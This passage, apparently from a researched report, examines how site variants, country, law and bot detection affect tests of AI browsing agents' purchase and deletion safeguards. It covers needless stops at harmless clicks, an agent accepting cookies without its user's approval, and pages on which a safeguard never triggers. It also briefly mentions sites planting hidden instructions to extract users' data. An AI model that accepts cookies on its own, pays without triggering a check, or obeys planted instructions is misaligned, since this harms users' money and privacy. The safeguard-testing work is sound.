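They instead built a browser extension that records a person changing a setting. Before each run, a program repeats those clicks on the live site, checks whether the setting is on or off, and changes it if necessary. For a task about ending old login sessions, the program first logs in five times to create some. This works well for settings that the user can change back. It can't undo a sent message or a completed payment, so testing a safeguard for those actions requires either a supply of fresh accounts or a site that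 the tester controls.

The researchers also used the program to start the same task from two different states. For example, an agent might have to turn off email notifications, first on an account where they were on and then on one where they were already off. In the second case, the agent should leave the switch alone, because clicking it would turn the emails back on. The study's preprint reports results for 62 such tasks, most of which involved turning something off. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 41 when the settings started on, but only 26 when they started off. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 49 and 47, respectively. Both are older models, and current ones may do better. But a tester who used only accounts with the settings on would have measured a 66% success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when its rate across both starting states was 54%.

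For ethical reasons, the team could not share the accounts it used, so other researchers can't repeat the study on them. The study also left out banks and sites that require strict identity checks, which are among the sites where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Giving the agent a history

History can also change what an agent does without changing the page. If a user asks for "my usual coffee filters", an agent with access to past orders can choose a brand, while an agent without them has to guess or ask. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use history in this way, with 200 artificial users and 317 live websites. An AI model invented each user's preferences, and an AI agent browsed real sites accordingly, for example by repeatedly choosing mystery novels. The histories therefore combine real clicks and pages with invented people and dates.

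Agents using one model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed about 2% of the single-site preference tasks without the user's history and about 60% when given relevant notes from it. The websites did not receive these notes, so the study measures how history changes an agent's choices, not how it changes the page. The study also left out tasks in which the agent would need to ask the user a question. This omission matters for safeguard testing because an agent that can fill in a missing detail from the user's history may ask less often than the same agent on an empty account.

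Yang, Ki and colleagues also repeated part of their evaluation three times to see how much results on live sites varied. For each combination of model, method and type of task, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.4 percentage points. They had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible and attributed most of the remaining variation to the websites.

The close agreement between the three runs suggests that average scores on live sites can be fairly stable, but it is much weaker evidence about individual pages. If 30 tasks changed from success to failure between runs and 30 others changed the other way, the average would stay the same. The runs also used the same test setup, so they don't show that the agent would do equally well from another user's phone or with a saved card.

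## How country, language and local law change the page and the consequence

A shop can also change its checkout based on the country it thinks the customer is in. Some differences, such as the currency, affect only how the page looks. Others come from the law, which can set the wording of the order button and give the customer a right to return the goods. A customer in Cologne may therefore be able to easily undo an order that would be final in Chicago.

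### How a site infers a country

A site can infer a visitor's country by looking up their IP address in a database that matches addresses to places. It can also use the browser's language setting, the country stored in the customer's account, and the delivery address. None of these is fully reliable. A browser set to German might be in Austria, and a delivery address might belong to a friend abroad.

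The site also gets this information at different times. The network address and language setting come with the first request, the account country comes with login, and a new delivery address often comes only during checkout. A site can therefore change the country it assigns to a visitor partway through a task.

Suppose the coffee-filter shop sells in both Germany and the US. A customer who lives in Cologne is visiting New York and asks an agent to order filters for delivery to their home. The network address points to the US, but the language setting, account and delivery address point to Germany. The shop might show its American pages and then refuse the German address, or switch to its German pages at login. Sites handle such conflicts differently, so a tester has to try these combinations on each site.

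The country can also affect when the agent learns the full price. American shops usually add sales tax once they know where the goods are going. If a user sets a limit of $20 and the filters cost $19, an 8% tax brings the total to $20.52. A safeguard that checked only the product page would let the agent overspend. In the EU, the shop must give the total price, including taxes, before the customer is committed.

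Under EU rules on cross-border consumer contracts, a customer's legal rights depend mainly on where they live and whether the seller targets that country, not on which country's version of the page they see. The customer from Cologne could have German rights even on a page that is in English, charges in dollars and doesn't mention those rights.

### The user's browser and the provider's browser

Google's Chrome agent works in the user's own browser, while OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent used a remote browser. This affects which clues a site receives about the user's country.

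| Clue | Agent in the user's own browser | Agent in a provider's remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The user's home, office or phone connection | Usually the provider's data centre, possibly in another country |
| Language setting | The user's | The provider's default, unless the provider copies the user's |
| Account country | Available wherever the user is already logged in | Available only after a login in the remote browser |
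| Delivery address | From the account or the user | From the account or the user |

A user in Cologne could therefore get the shop's German checkout from an agent on their own laptop and its American checkout from a remote agent. The two kinds of agent also need different tests. With an agent in the user's own browser, the network address can be in any country where the product has users. With a remote agent, many users share a few data-centre locations, so the developer can cover those and concentrate on varying the account and delivery address. (Some sites also block traffic from data centres.)

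A developer can test a website as a visitor from another country by using a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. But that computer may not be in the country the VPN company advertises. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) checked 221 network addresses from four VPN companies. A location database listed 24 of them in a different country from the one advertised. Another 24 passed that check but failed a test based on how long signals took to reach them, which suggested that the computers were somewhere else.

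Mismatches in location databases are probably the bigger problem for a safeguard tester. If a shop's database lists a supposedly German IP address as Dutch, the tester may get the Dutch checkout. If the database lists the address as German but the computer is in Prague, the shop will probably still show the German checkout. Databases can also disagree with each other, so the tester should check which country's page loaded.

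Singh and colleagues used these VPNs to load 1,000 websites in each of 14 countries, with all four running at the same time, and discarded the results from any address that failed either check. Even within one country, the choice of VPN changed which servers the browser reached and which countries those servers were in, though the hosting companies stayed largely the same. The study measured this infrastructure, not page content, so it doesn't show that two German VPNs would produce different checkout buttons. The differences are still a reason to record which VPN a test used, as well as the country.

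### Separating the network from ordinary page changes

Pages seen from two locations can also differ because of an A/B test or a change to the site between visits. In *The Blind Men and the Internet*, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of the network from these other causes. They visited 5,000 popular websites from four vantage points: a university, a nearby home, an Amazon data centre about 800 kilometres away, and Tor, a network that hides a visitor's location.

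At each vantage point, the researchers used three browser configurations. The first ran Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, without a visible window, as many automated tools do. The second ran it with a normal window on a virtual screen. The third also used a normal window but identified its operating system as Windows when it was Linux. They repeated every combination five times, for a total of 300,000 crawls of up to four pages each.

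The researchers started each crawl from all four places at once to reduce differences caused by timing. In all but 11 of the 75,000 sets, the four crawls started within one second of each other. Each page visit used a new browser with an empty profile, so nothing carried over from earlier visits. Because some pages use random numbers to choose their content, the researchers also replaced the browser's random-number function with one that gave the same sequence each time.

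These controls could not remove differences due to A/B tests, because each new profile could be assigned to a different test group, and replacing the random-number function had no effect on content that a site chose on its server. The study had no twin browsers at the same vantage point, like those Hannak and colleagues used, to measure this noise directly. In *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, Zeber, Bird and colleagues (2020) measured how much simultaneous crawls differed before testing the effects of time, network type and operating system.

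Jueckstock and colleagues found no dramatic differences among the networks other than Tor. About 12% of pages showed signs of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) through Tor, compared with about 8% on the other networks. The home connection accounted for 29% of all failed page visits, the university for 21% and the data centre for 20%. But the home crawls ran on a single computer with limited capacity, so many of the home failures probably had nothing to do with how websites treated home users.

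The clearest sign of different treatment was in embedded content from other companies, such as advertisements. Some sources of this content loaded fairly often at the university and the home but never at the data centre. The researchers found no similar group that loaded only at the data centre, so local advertising is an unlikely explanation.

The study by Jueckstock and colleagues compared types of network rather than countries, since the home, university and data centre were all in the same region. For differences between countries, it cites an earlier study of online shops by Iordanou and colleagues, which found that location and A/B tests explained more of the differences between customers than browsing history did.

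The same team's follow-up, *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (2021), found that browser configuration alone could shift 19% of the known advertising and tracking domains a crawl encountered. The choice of network had a similar but smaller effect.

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) tested a question similar to that of the 2019 study. It ran two AI agents on 2,000 sites, with and without a service that routed their traffic through home connections. One agent encountered almost exactly the same number of tracking companies per page either way, while the other encountered slightly fewer through the home connections. The two sets of crawls took place weeks apart, so that small difference could have another cause.

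These studies suggest that changing the type of network has a fairly small effect if the country stays the same, and that the browser's configuration matters at least as much. However, they mostly measured advertising and tracking and did not compare checkout buttons, for which the law provides better evidence.

### The words on the order button

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU*, the Consumer Rights Directive, regulates the button that commits an online customer to pay. Under Article 8(2), the label must consist only of the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase. Directly before the order, the shop must also show the main features of the product, the total price and, for a subscription, its duration. If the label doesn't comply, the order isn't binding on the customer.

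The coffee-filter shop's "Get it Friday" button would almost certainly break this rule, because it doesn't mention payment. A one-click purchase could still be legal in the EU if the shop put the price and product details next to a properly labelled button, since the directive doesn't require a separate review page. Designing a safeguard to rely on a review page at every European checkout would therefore repeat the mistake in the original example.

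Germany's version of the rule uses the words "zahlungspflichtig bestellen", as the Bundestag's *Drucksache 17/8805* sets out. A safeguard that looks for "Place order" would miss this phrase, but a developer could easily add it. Shops that break the law are harder to prepare for. Caspers Mock, a German law firm, describes a shop selling online seminars whose final button read "Buy now and proceed to payment". In 2026, an appeal court in Celle indicated that this label was not clear enough and that the shop's appeal had no prospect of success.

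The wording suggests that payment is still a step away, so an agent might reasonably click and expect another chance to stop. In the earlier judgment, the regional court Landgericht Hildesheim (2026) also dealt with an ordering process in which clicking "Complete order" opened another window over the page. Even if the customer isn't legally bound in such a case, the shop may already have taken the money, and getting it back could require a complaint or a lawsuit.

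Cookie banners also vary by country, and Sakib and colleagues note that sites show them less often in the US than in the EU. In a separate crawl of 445 sites, one of their agents was told to dismiss anything that blocked the page. It clicked an explicit "accept" button 201 times and "reject" once. The agent used a small open model, so others may behave differently. But a developer who tested only from the US would see fewer of these banners and could miss an agent's tendency to accept cookies without its user's approval.

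### Buttons for withdrawing and cancelling

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required online shops to provide a withdrawal function for purchases that the customer has a right to reverse. Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) gives the text of the new Article 11a. The shop must provide a control labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period. The customer then gives a name, the contract details and a way to receive confirmation, and clicks a button labelled "confirm withdrawal".

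The page can still differ within the EU, because each country has to put the directive into its own law. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, reported shortly before the deadline that France and Germany had done so but Belgium had not. In Germany, the control is labelled "Vertrag widerrufen" ("withdraw from contract"), according to Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association.

Since July 2022, Germany has also required a cancellation button for continuing contracts such as subscriptions. The button leads to a page where the customer identifies the contract and chooses when it should end. A second button, labelled "jetzt kündigen" ("cancel now"), sends the cancellation, according to the legal text in DSSV (2022), a guide from a fitness industry association. The rule doesn't cover financial services. Noerr's *Cancellation button in online sales* (2025) reports that Germany's Federal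 Court of Justice has applied the rule even to fixed-term contracts that the customer pays for in a single payment.

In both procedures, the first button only opens a form, and the second has the legal effect. A safeguard that stops the agent at the first button makes a false stop, and one that lets the agent click the second without permission misses a high-consequence action.

A German page may also offer both procedures for the same contract, with different results. Suppose a customer pays €60 for a year of coffee filters. Ten days after the first packet arrives, they tell an agent to "cancel the subscription". If the agent withdraws from the contract, the shop must refund the €60 once the customer returns the packet. If the agent uses the cancellation button instead, the contract might end after a year, with no refund. The customer's instruction doesn't make clear which button to click,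 so the agent should ask.

### Cancelling a subscription in the United States

The US has no national equivalent of Germany's cancellation button. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The ruling restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans where the seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer declines, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.

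The FTC started its rulemaking again in March 2026 by asking for public comments. Regulatory Oversight (2026), a legal blog, notes that the agency didn't propose any wording and asked whether a new rule was necessary. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act still applies to online subscriptions, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). The act requires clear terms, the customer's informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges, but doesn't prescribe a button or its label.

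Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as they are to start, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). A company could add an online cancellation page for New Yorkers only in response. If a New Yorker then used an agent running on a server in Virginia, the site might locate the user in Virginia and hide the page. The agent could wrongly conclude that the user had to cancel by phone.

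### What the customer can undo

The Consumer Rights Directive gives customers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts when they arrive. For services and downloads, it starts when the customer makes the contract. If the shop doesn't tell the customer about this right, the period can last up to 12 months longer.

US federal law gives customers no general right to return an online purchase just because they changed their mind. The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule allows three days to cancel some purchases made at home or at temporary locations, but it doesn't cover online sales. Whether an American customer can return the coffee filters therefore depends mostly on the shop's policy, which may be more generous than EU law or make every sale final.

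The European right of withdrawal also has exceptions, including goods made to the customer's specifications, goods that spoil quickly, and hotel rooms or rental cars booked for a specific date. If an agent buys a plain mug in Germany, the user can return it, but probably not if the agent accepted an offer of free engraving. A safeguard that checked only the price on the payment page would treat the two orders the same.

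Downloads have a similar exception. The customer loses the right to withdraw once the download starts, but only if they agreed to this and acknowledged that they would lose the right. A German shop might ask for that agreement with a tick-box that its American page wouldn't need. Ticking the box costs no money, but it can make the purchase impossible to undo.

Even when the customer has a right to withdraw, doing so can be expensive. Suppose the filters cost €8, standard delivery €4 and express delivery €9. An agent chooses express, for a total of €17. If the customer withdraws, the shop must refund the €8 and the €4 that standard delivery would have cost, but not the extra €5. If the customer also pays €5 to send the filters back, they get back only €7 of the €17.

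### One purchase in Germany and the United States

Suppose two customers with saved cards, one in Cologne and one in Chicago, each ask an agent to buy a packet of coffee filters. The German page follows the law, and the American shop treats the sale as final.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Final button | "Zahlungspflichtig bestellen" | "Get it Friday" |
| Steps before payment | Price and product details directly before the button, possibly on the same page | One click, with no review page |
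| Return after a change of mind | Within 14 days of delivery, usually at the customer's expense for postage | None under the shop's policy |
| Correct decision if the user said "ask before paying" | Stop before the button | Stop before the button |
| Correct decision if the user said "ask only if I couldn't return it" | Buy without asking | Stop before the button |

An agent told to ask before paying should ask in both countries. The right to return the filters doesn't give it permission to buy them. But the payment is much harder for the safeguard to recognise on the American page, so a pass on the German page would be weak evidence that the safeguard would also stop there.

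If the safeguard is instructed to ask only about purchases that can't be returned, it should stop for this purchase in the US but not in Germany. A tester who expected the same decision in both countries would wrongly record either a miss in Germany or a false stop in the US. The tester therefore has to work out the right answer for each country, using the shop's return policy as well as the law.

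## How sites treat visitors they identify as automated

Websites can also treat visitors differently depending on whether they seem to be people or machines. A shop might let a customer reach the checkout but block an AI agent working for the same customer. A tester whose agent is blocked learns nothing about the safeguard, because the agent never has a chance to buy anything.

### How a site can respond

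A site that identifies a visitor as an agent has five main options.

| Response | What the agent receives | Effect on a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | The page a person would get | The test can go ahead |
| Challenge | A puzzle, or a hidden check that runs in the background | The test may stop, or continue as normal |
| Refusal | An error or a notice | The agent never reaches the risky action |
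| Simplified text page | The page's information without its layout or scripts | The agent can read about a product but may have no button to click |
| Separate interface | Commands for searching and ordering | The agent can buy without opening a web page |

Parvez (2026) explains in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that some sites block agents on purpose or for security reasons, while others mistake them for scrapers, which are programs that copy content in bulk. Testers often can't tell from an error page why a site blocked the agent.

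### Agents that declare themselves and agents that don't

An agent can declare itself by sending a recognisable name with each request, and its developer can publish the network addresses it uses. Because other software can copy a name, some agents also sign part of each request with a cryptographic key. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for these signatures, is voluntary. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that didn't use it, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet.

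If an agent doesn't identify itself as automated, the site has to infer this from its network address, browser details and behaviour. The site may therefore recognise the agent on one visit and mistake it for a person on another.

A declaration can also identify who is using the agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now use a hashed user ID, a code that stands for a single user, to act against one account behind a shared agent. Two people using the same agent could then get different responses from the same site, even at the same moment.

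### Cloudflare's rules for pages with advertising

Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, so its default settings affect many sites. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced new defaults for three types of automated traffic. "Search" covers programs that index pages, "Training" covers those that collect data for AI models, and "Agent" covers software acting for a person, such as Gemini or Claude controlling Chrome.

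Cloudflare planned, from 15 September 2026, to block Agent and Training traffic on pages with ads, but only for domains new to its network. Search traffic would still get through, and site owners could change all these settings. Cloudflare reasoned that an ad shows the owner wants a person to see the page.

Because the rule applies to individual pages, a site could treat an agent differently from one page to the next. If the coffee-filter shop shows ads on its product pages but not at the checkout, an agent might be unable to open the page for the filters but still able to pay for a basket the user had already filled. Cloudflare has a separate category, "Transact", for software that completes purchases, but doesn't mention it in the new defaults.

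Cloudflare changed what "Verified" means for a bot. To get this status, the operator has to represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. Cloudflare used to let verified bots in by default, but now a site must also allow the bot's category, so sites can still refuse an agent that openly declares itself.

### Text pages for AI visitors

Some sites offer AI systems a plain text version of a page. A program can list its preferred formats in its request, and the site can choose one of them. Cloudflare's *Tools to prepare your site for the agentic Internet* (2026) introduces a chart that compares the formats AI systems request with the formats a site provides.

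Akamai, another large network company, sells tools that let a site give AI visitors different content. Butcher (2026) explains the process in *Your Website Now Has Two Audiences*. When an AI crawler's request reaches Akamai's network, the software identifies the crawler. It then takes the product information from the same source as the human page, removes the navigation, scripts and styling, and sends the result as simple HTML or plain text. Human visitors still get the usual page.

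Butcher's article is mainly about crawlers, many of which can't run the scripts that fill in a modern product page. It doesn't report how many sites use the system or whether they send text pages to shopping agents.

The article also describes how saved copies of pages can give AI systems last week's price. Suppose the filters cost $18 last week and $21 now, and the user has told the agent to ask before spending more than $20. A safeguard that relied on the old text page would let the agent buy the filters without asking. Akamai's version avoids this by looking up the current price for every request.

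### Amazon, Walmart and the split among retailers

Meta launched a shopping agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it 12 days later, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Muse's users saw a notice that unauthorised agents break Amazon's conditions of use.

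Other companies have been more welcoming. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, accepted Muse. Walmart announced on 21 October that it would let outside agents shop through a separate interface called Agent Gateway. The company said its ordinary site could be slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026). Approved agents can use the gateway to search Walmart's stock and place orders (Сизов, 2026, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway*).

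Walmart planned to give each agent its own profile in the customer's account. The customer could require approval for every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50 or $100, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

These controls would be useful to customers, but they could make a safeguard test harder to interpret. If Walmart's approval setting stops a purchase, the tester might wrongly credit the agent's own safeguard. To separate the two, a tester could set Walmart's limit at $50, tell the agent to ask before spending more than $20, and then have it buy something for $30. Walmart would allow that purchase, so only the agent's safeguard could stop it.

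In late November, American Express warned customers that agents that sign in with the customers' credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

### Telling seven agents from people

Wang and colleagues tested whether a site could recognise agents that don't declare themselves. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum post. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Meta's Manus, each completed about 1,000 runs. The researchers also asked 56 students to do each task three times on their own computers.

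The site recorded visitors' browser fingerprints, which include details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and their behaviour, including typing, scrolling and mouse movements. People moved the mouse continuously and typed at uneven speeds, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each click.

The researchers then trained a classifier to decide whether each visit came from a person or from one of the seven agents. They measured its accuracy with the $F_1$ score:

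$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of visits the classifier attributed to an agent that really came from it. Recall $R$ is the share of the agent's visits that the classifier labelled correctly. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| Information used | Score on familiar tasks | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
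| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser fingerprints worked less well because some agents shared them. On a Mac, for instance, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use all had the same fingerprint. The fingerprints of agents running on a local computer mostly matched that computer, so an agent on a user's laptop could look quite different from the same agent on a tester's machine.

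A real site would probably do worse than these near-perfect scores suggest. The classifier only had to choose among people and seven agents it had already seen, and all the people were students. The scores on new tasks are a better guide, though they come from the same website.

Wang and colleagues also measured how quickly the classifier could recognise a visitor. With both types of information, its score levelled off after about a minute. Most of the agents needed up to three minutes to finish a task, so a site could treat an agent as a person at first, then block it or change the page before the agent paid.

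In a separate test, the researchers turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free service. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks, probably because it had declared itself to Cloudflare. The other six agents, which were undeclared, got through, although Cloudflare blocked some related requests from their providers' servers. The test predated the September defaults and didn't include Cloudflare's paid products.

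### Refusals after the first page

Sakib and colleagues also sent conventional crawlers, which follow links using fixed rules, to the 2,000 sites that their two AI agents visited. Twenty-six people browsed some of the same sites. The researchers counted a refusal when a site returned one of two standard error codes, so they could have missed a notice like Amazon's if a site sent it as an ordinary page.

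On landing pages, the agents and crawlers had similar refusal rates, between about 5% and 8%. The rates differed later in the visit. A standard crawler using the Chromium browser was refused on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages, while neither agent's refusal rate rose. The software controlling the browser seemed to matter more than whether an AI model was choosing the links.

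The 0.2% rate is much lower than the overall rate for landing pages because it covers only sites where every crawler recorded at least six pages. A site that blocked a crawler immediately would usually not qualify, since the crawler would have few links to follow.

The people's results were closer to the agents' than to the crawlers'. On later pages that people had also visited, sites never refused the agents and refused people at most 0.4% of the time, but they refused crawlers using standard automation software 3.9% to 7.2% of the time. Hidden bot checks were a poor guide to refusals, because they appeared more often for the agents (on 17% to 24% of pages) than for the conventional crawlers, even though sites refused the agents less often.

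The study measured blocking and tracking, not safeguards, and the crawlers visited only public pages without logging in, so the results don't show how agents fare at a checkout. The agents' main visits ended by 4 September, before Cloudflare's new defaults were due, but a smaller run of one agent in October also showed no increase after the landing page.

Malicious sites can also target agents with hidden instructions designed to extract their users' private information.

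### The same agent under another identity

A developer may test an agent under a different identity from the one it uses after release. Suppose the coffee-filter shop sends agents that declare themselves to a separate ordering interface, refuses visitors it infers are automated, and shows everyone else the ordinary checkout. The developer tests a remote agent that signs its requests, and the safeguard asks for approval before every order. The developer then releases the same agent as a browser extension that doesn't declare itself.

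If the shop's site identifies the extension as a human visitor, the agent gets the ordinary checkout with its one-click button. The model and its instructions are the same as in the test, but the test never included that button. A shop may also refuse an automated test browser but accept the released product.

The test should therefore use the same type of browser and the same declaration as the product, as well as a similar network location.

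### How blocking can hide misses

Blocking also removes some tasks from a test, and the remaining tasks may be easier for the safeguard. Suppose a developer plans 200 purchases that all require the user's approval. The safeguard misses three of the 150 purchases at shops with a review page (2%) and ten of the 50 at shops with one-click checkout (20%). If all the tests ran, the overall miss rate would be 13/200, or 6.5%.

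Now suppose that the one-click shops have stricter bot detection and refuse the test agent on 40 of those 50 purchases. The other ten produce two misses, so the developer would measure five misses in 160 purchases, or 3.1%. If the test harness also counts the 40 refusals as successes because no unapproved purchase occurred, the measured miss rate drops to 2.5%. Test plans should therefore record refused visits separately.

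If the shops refuse users' agents just as often, 3.1% is a fair estimate of the miss rate for the purchases those agents can attempt. But if the shops let users' agents in, the miss rate that users face is 6.5%.

Refusals on later pages are a particular problem because payment and deletion usually come near the end of a task. Suppose a purchase takes five pages after the landing page, and each page refuses the test agent at the standard crawler's rate of 10.4%. If the refusals were independent, about 42% of purchases would fail before the end ($1 - 0.896^5$). If the same 10.4% of sites refused every page, only about 10% would fail. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between, since some sites block much more than others. A test that checked only whether the landing page loaded would miss almost all of these failures.

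## How a different page changes what a safeguard does

An agent that gets past a shop's bot detection can still reach a page that its safeguard handles badly. The safeguard may misread a label or layout, the click that commits the user may come earlier or later than expected, the same click may do something different, or the agent may take a path on which the safeguard never runs.

### From a changed page to a missed stop

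Suppose the coffee-filter shop is testing the wording of the last button in its checkout. Half of its customers see "Place order" and the other half see "Send my filters". Both buttons charge the card for the same amount at the same point. A safeguard that recognises "Place order" but takes "Send my filters" for a delivery option will miss every purchase by the second group. Real sites do test such wording, as the fitness-tracker company did with "learn more" and "buy now". (EU law would probably not allow the second label.)

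A new layout can cause the same kind of error. If the phone version keeps the button at the bottom of the screen while the total scrolls out of view, a safeguard that works from screenshots may have to judge the click without knowing the price.

A shop can also change when it charges the customer. In one variant, customers enter an address, then a card, and then press "Place order" on a review page. In another, the shop charges the card as soon as the customer submits it, and the next page is a receipt that lists the same goods and total as the review page. A safeguard that waits for a page listing the goods and total will still stop and ask the user, but only after the shop has taken the money.

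Sometimes the button looks the same and is in the same place on both pages, but clicking it has a different effect. Suppose two customers both see "Place order" under a total of $18, but one page also has a preselected box, in small print, for a monthly delivery. The safeguard displays "Buy coffee filters for $18?" to both customers. Both agree, and one of them starts a subscription. A tester who checked only whether the safeguard paused for confirmation would record a pass for both, so the test also needs to check whether the question accurately described what the click would do.

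Finally, some safeguards run only under certain conditions. Chrome's fixed rule about sensitive sites, for example, applies when the agent opens a site on a list. Suppose a developer writes a safeguard that runs only when the page's address contains "checkout". One variant of the shop has a separate checkout page with such an address. The other opens a payment panel on top of the product page and the address stays the same, so the agent can pay without triggering the safeguard.

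### How a variant can add needless stops

A variant can also make a safeguard interrupt harmless clicks. Suppose a safeguard stops at any button that mentions an order or a payment, and a shop has two variants of a three-step checkout that do the same thing.

| Step | Variant A | Variant B | What the click does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Continue" | "Review order" | Opens the next page |
| 2 | "Continue" | "Choose how to pay" | Opens the next page |
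| 3 | "Place order" | "Place order" | Charges the card |

The safeguard stops once on variant A, at the right place, and three times on variant B. Its miss rate is zero on both, but its false stop rate rises from 0% on A to 100% on B. The user of variant B also has to answer two unnecessary questions before the important one, which makes a careless answer more likely.

### WebGuard's ratings of single clicks

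In July 2025, Zheng and colleagues released WebGuard, a dataset for training and testing safeguards that judge one action at a time. A model receives the state of the page $S$, the proposed action $A$ and the definitions of three risk levels $R$, and returns a rating $y$:

$$f(S, A, R) \rightarrow y, \qquad y \in \{\text{SAFE},\ \text{LOW},\ \text{HIGH}\}$$

The page state can be a screenshot with a box around the button, or a text outline of the page. A SAFE action, such as following a link, has no lasting effect. A LOW action, such as adding an item to a basket, has a minor effect that the user can reverse. A HIGH action, such as deleting an account or sending an email, has a significant or irreversible effect. The user can choose whether the agent pauses at LOW actions or only at HIGH ones.

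Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites. They started from a site's homepage and had up to an hour to find every action that would change something. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do.

The researchers then tested general-purpose models, which received only the instructions, and small Qwen2.5 models that they had trained on 1,982 of the labelled actions. They divided the remaining actions into four test sets by how similar their sites were to those in the training data. The table gives recall for HIGH actions, the share that the model also rated HIGH. If the agent pauses only at HIGH, the miss rate is 100% minus this figure. The ranges cover the two input formats.

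| Test set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | Same model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sites, new actions | 41–42% | 46–47% | 41–43% | 20% | 83% |
| New sites in familiar categories | 48–55% | 51–59% | 47–51% | 21% | 90% |
| New categories (social and entertainment) | 39–41% | 38–41% | 32–39% | 22% | 67% |
| Rarely visited sites | 24–44% | 40–48% | 26–31% | 14% | 86% |

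The general models missed about half of the HIGH actions or more. Training helped a great deal, but the trained model still missed a third of HIGH actions in new categories. On new sites in familiar categories it missed only about 10%, no worse than on sites from its training data. This is mildly encouraging about page variants, because it means an unfamiliar design doesn't always cause more misses. But the test sets contain different actions, and some may have been easier to judge.

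Zheng and colleagues don't describe recording several simultaneous versions of any site for WebGuard, so each label applies to the page that one annotator happened to get. In unclear cases, a reviewer could reopen the page from a saved link, and a site running an experiment might have served the reviewer a different version. WebGuard can help show how well a safeguard works on a new site, but it contains no pairs of checkout pages from the same shop at the same moment.

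The dataset did reveal false stops. A model rated a tick-box in a US passport application LOW instead of SAFE, although it only acknowledged the privacy terms. An agent set to pause at LOW would have interrupted the user unnecessarily. A model also rated a "Checkout" button HIGH, although it only opened the next step of a booking. The researchers attributed this error to the model's reliance on the label. A button with the same label might place the order on another site or in another variant, so neither always stopping at "Checkout" nor never stopping there would solve the problem.

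The general models in this test are now well over a year old. Newer ones such as GPT-5.5 seem to do better at asking first, but OpenAI measured this on different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### The same task in eight versions of an app

To find out what a page change does, a researcher has to change the page and keep the task the same. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, did this with six simple apps that they built themselves, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. They could reconfigure each app, which also makes such apps a possible source of test variants. Each app had a default version and seven others:

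- a black-and-white theme
- a dark theme
- a font that is hard to read
- German text
- long descriptions
- misleading descriptions
- text written to derail the agent

Seven agents attempted fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs.

On tasks that it completed in at least one version, the average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% in its best version to 4% in its worst. When the researchers asked it only to open a particular page, it succeeded in 93% of runs in the default version and in none in German. Some changes helped. Another small model, Qwen2.5-VL, opened the right page in 6% of default runs but in every run with misleading descriptions, for no obvious reason.

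UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, had to remove a saved place from a map. It succeeded in 93% of runs by default, 100% in German and 0% with the dark theme. This matters for safeguards because an agent that can't find the delete button may never propose the deletion that the safeguard should stop. A tester who used only the dark theme could record no misses and wrongly conclude that the safeguard worked.

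The larger models were more successful overall, but their success also varied across versions. Claude 4 Sonnet forwarded a message correctly in 20% of runs with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. Each percentage seems to come from only a handful of runs (20% could be one success in five), so chance may explain much of the gap. The evidence is stronger for the smaller models, Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, whose success varied more than twice as much across versions as it did across repeated runs in a single version.

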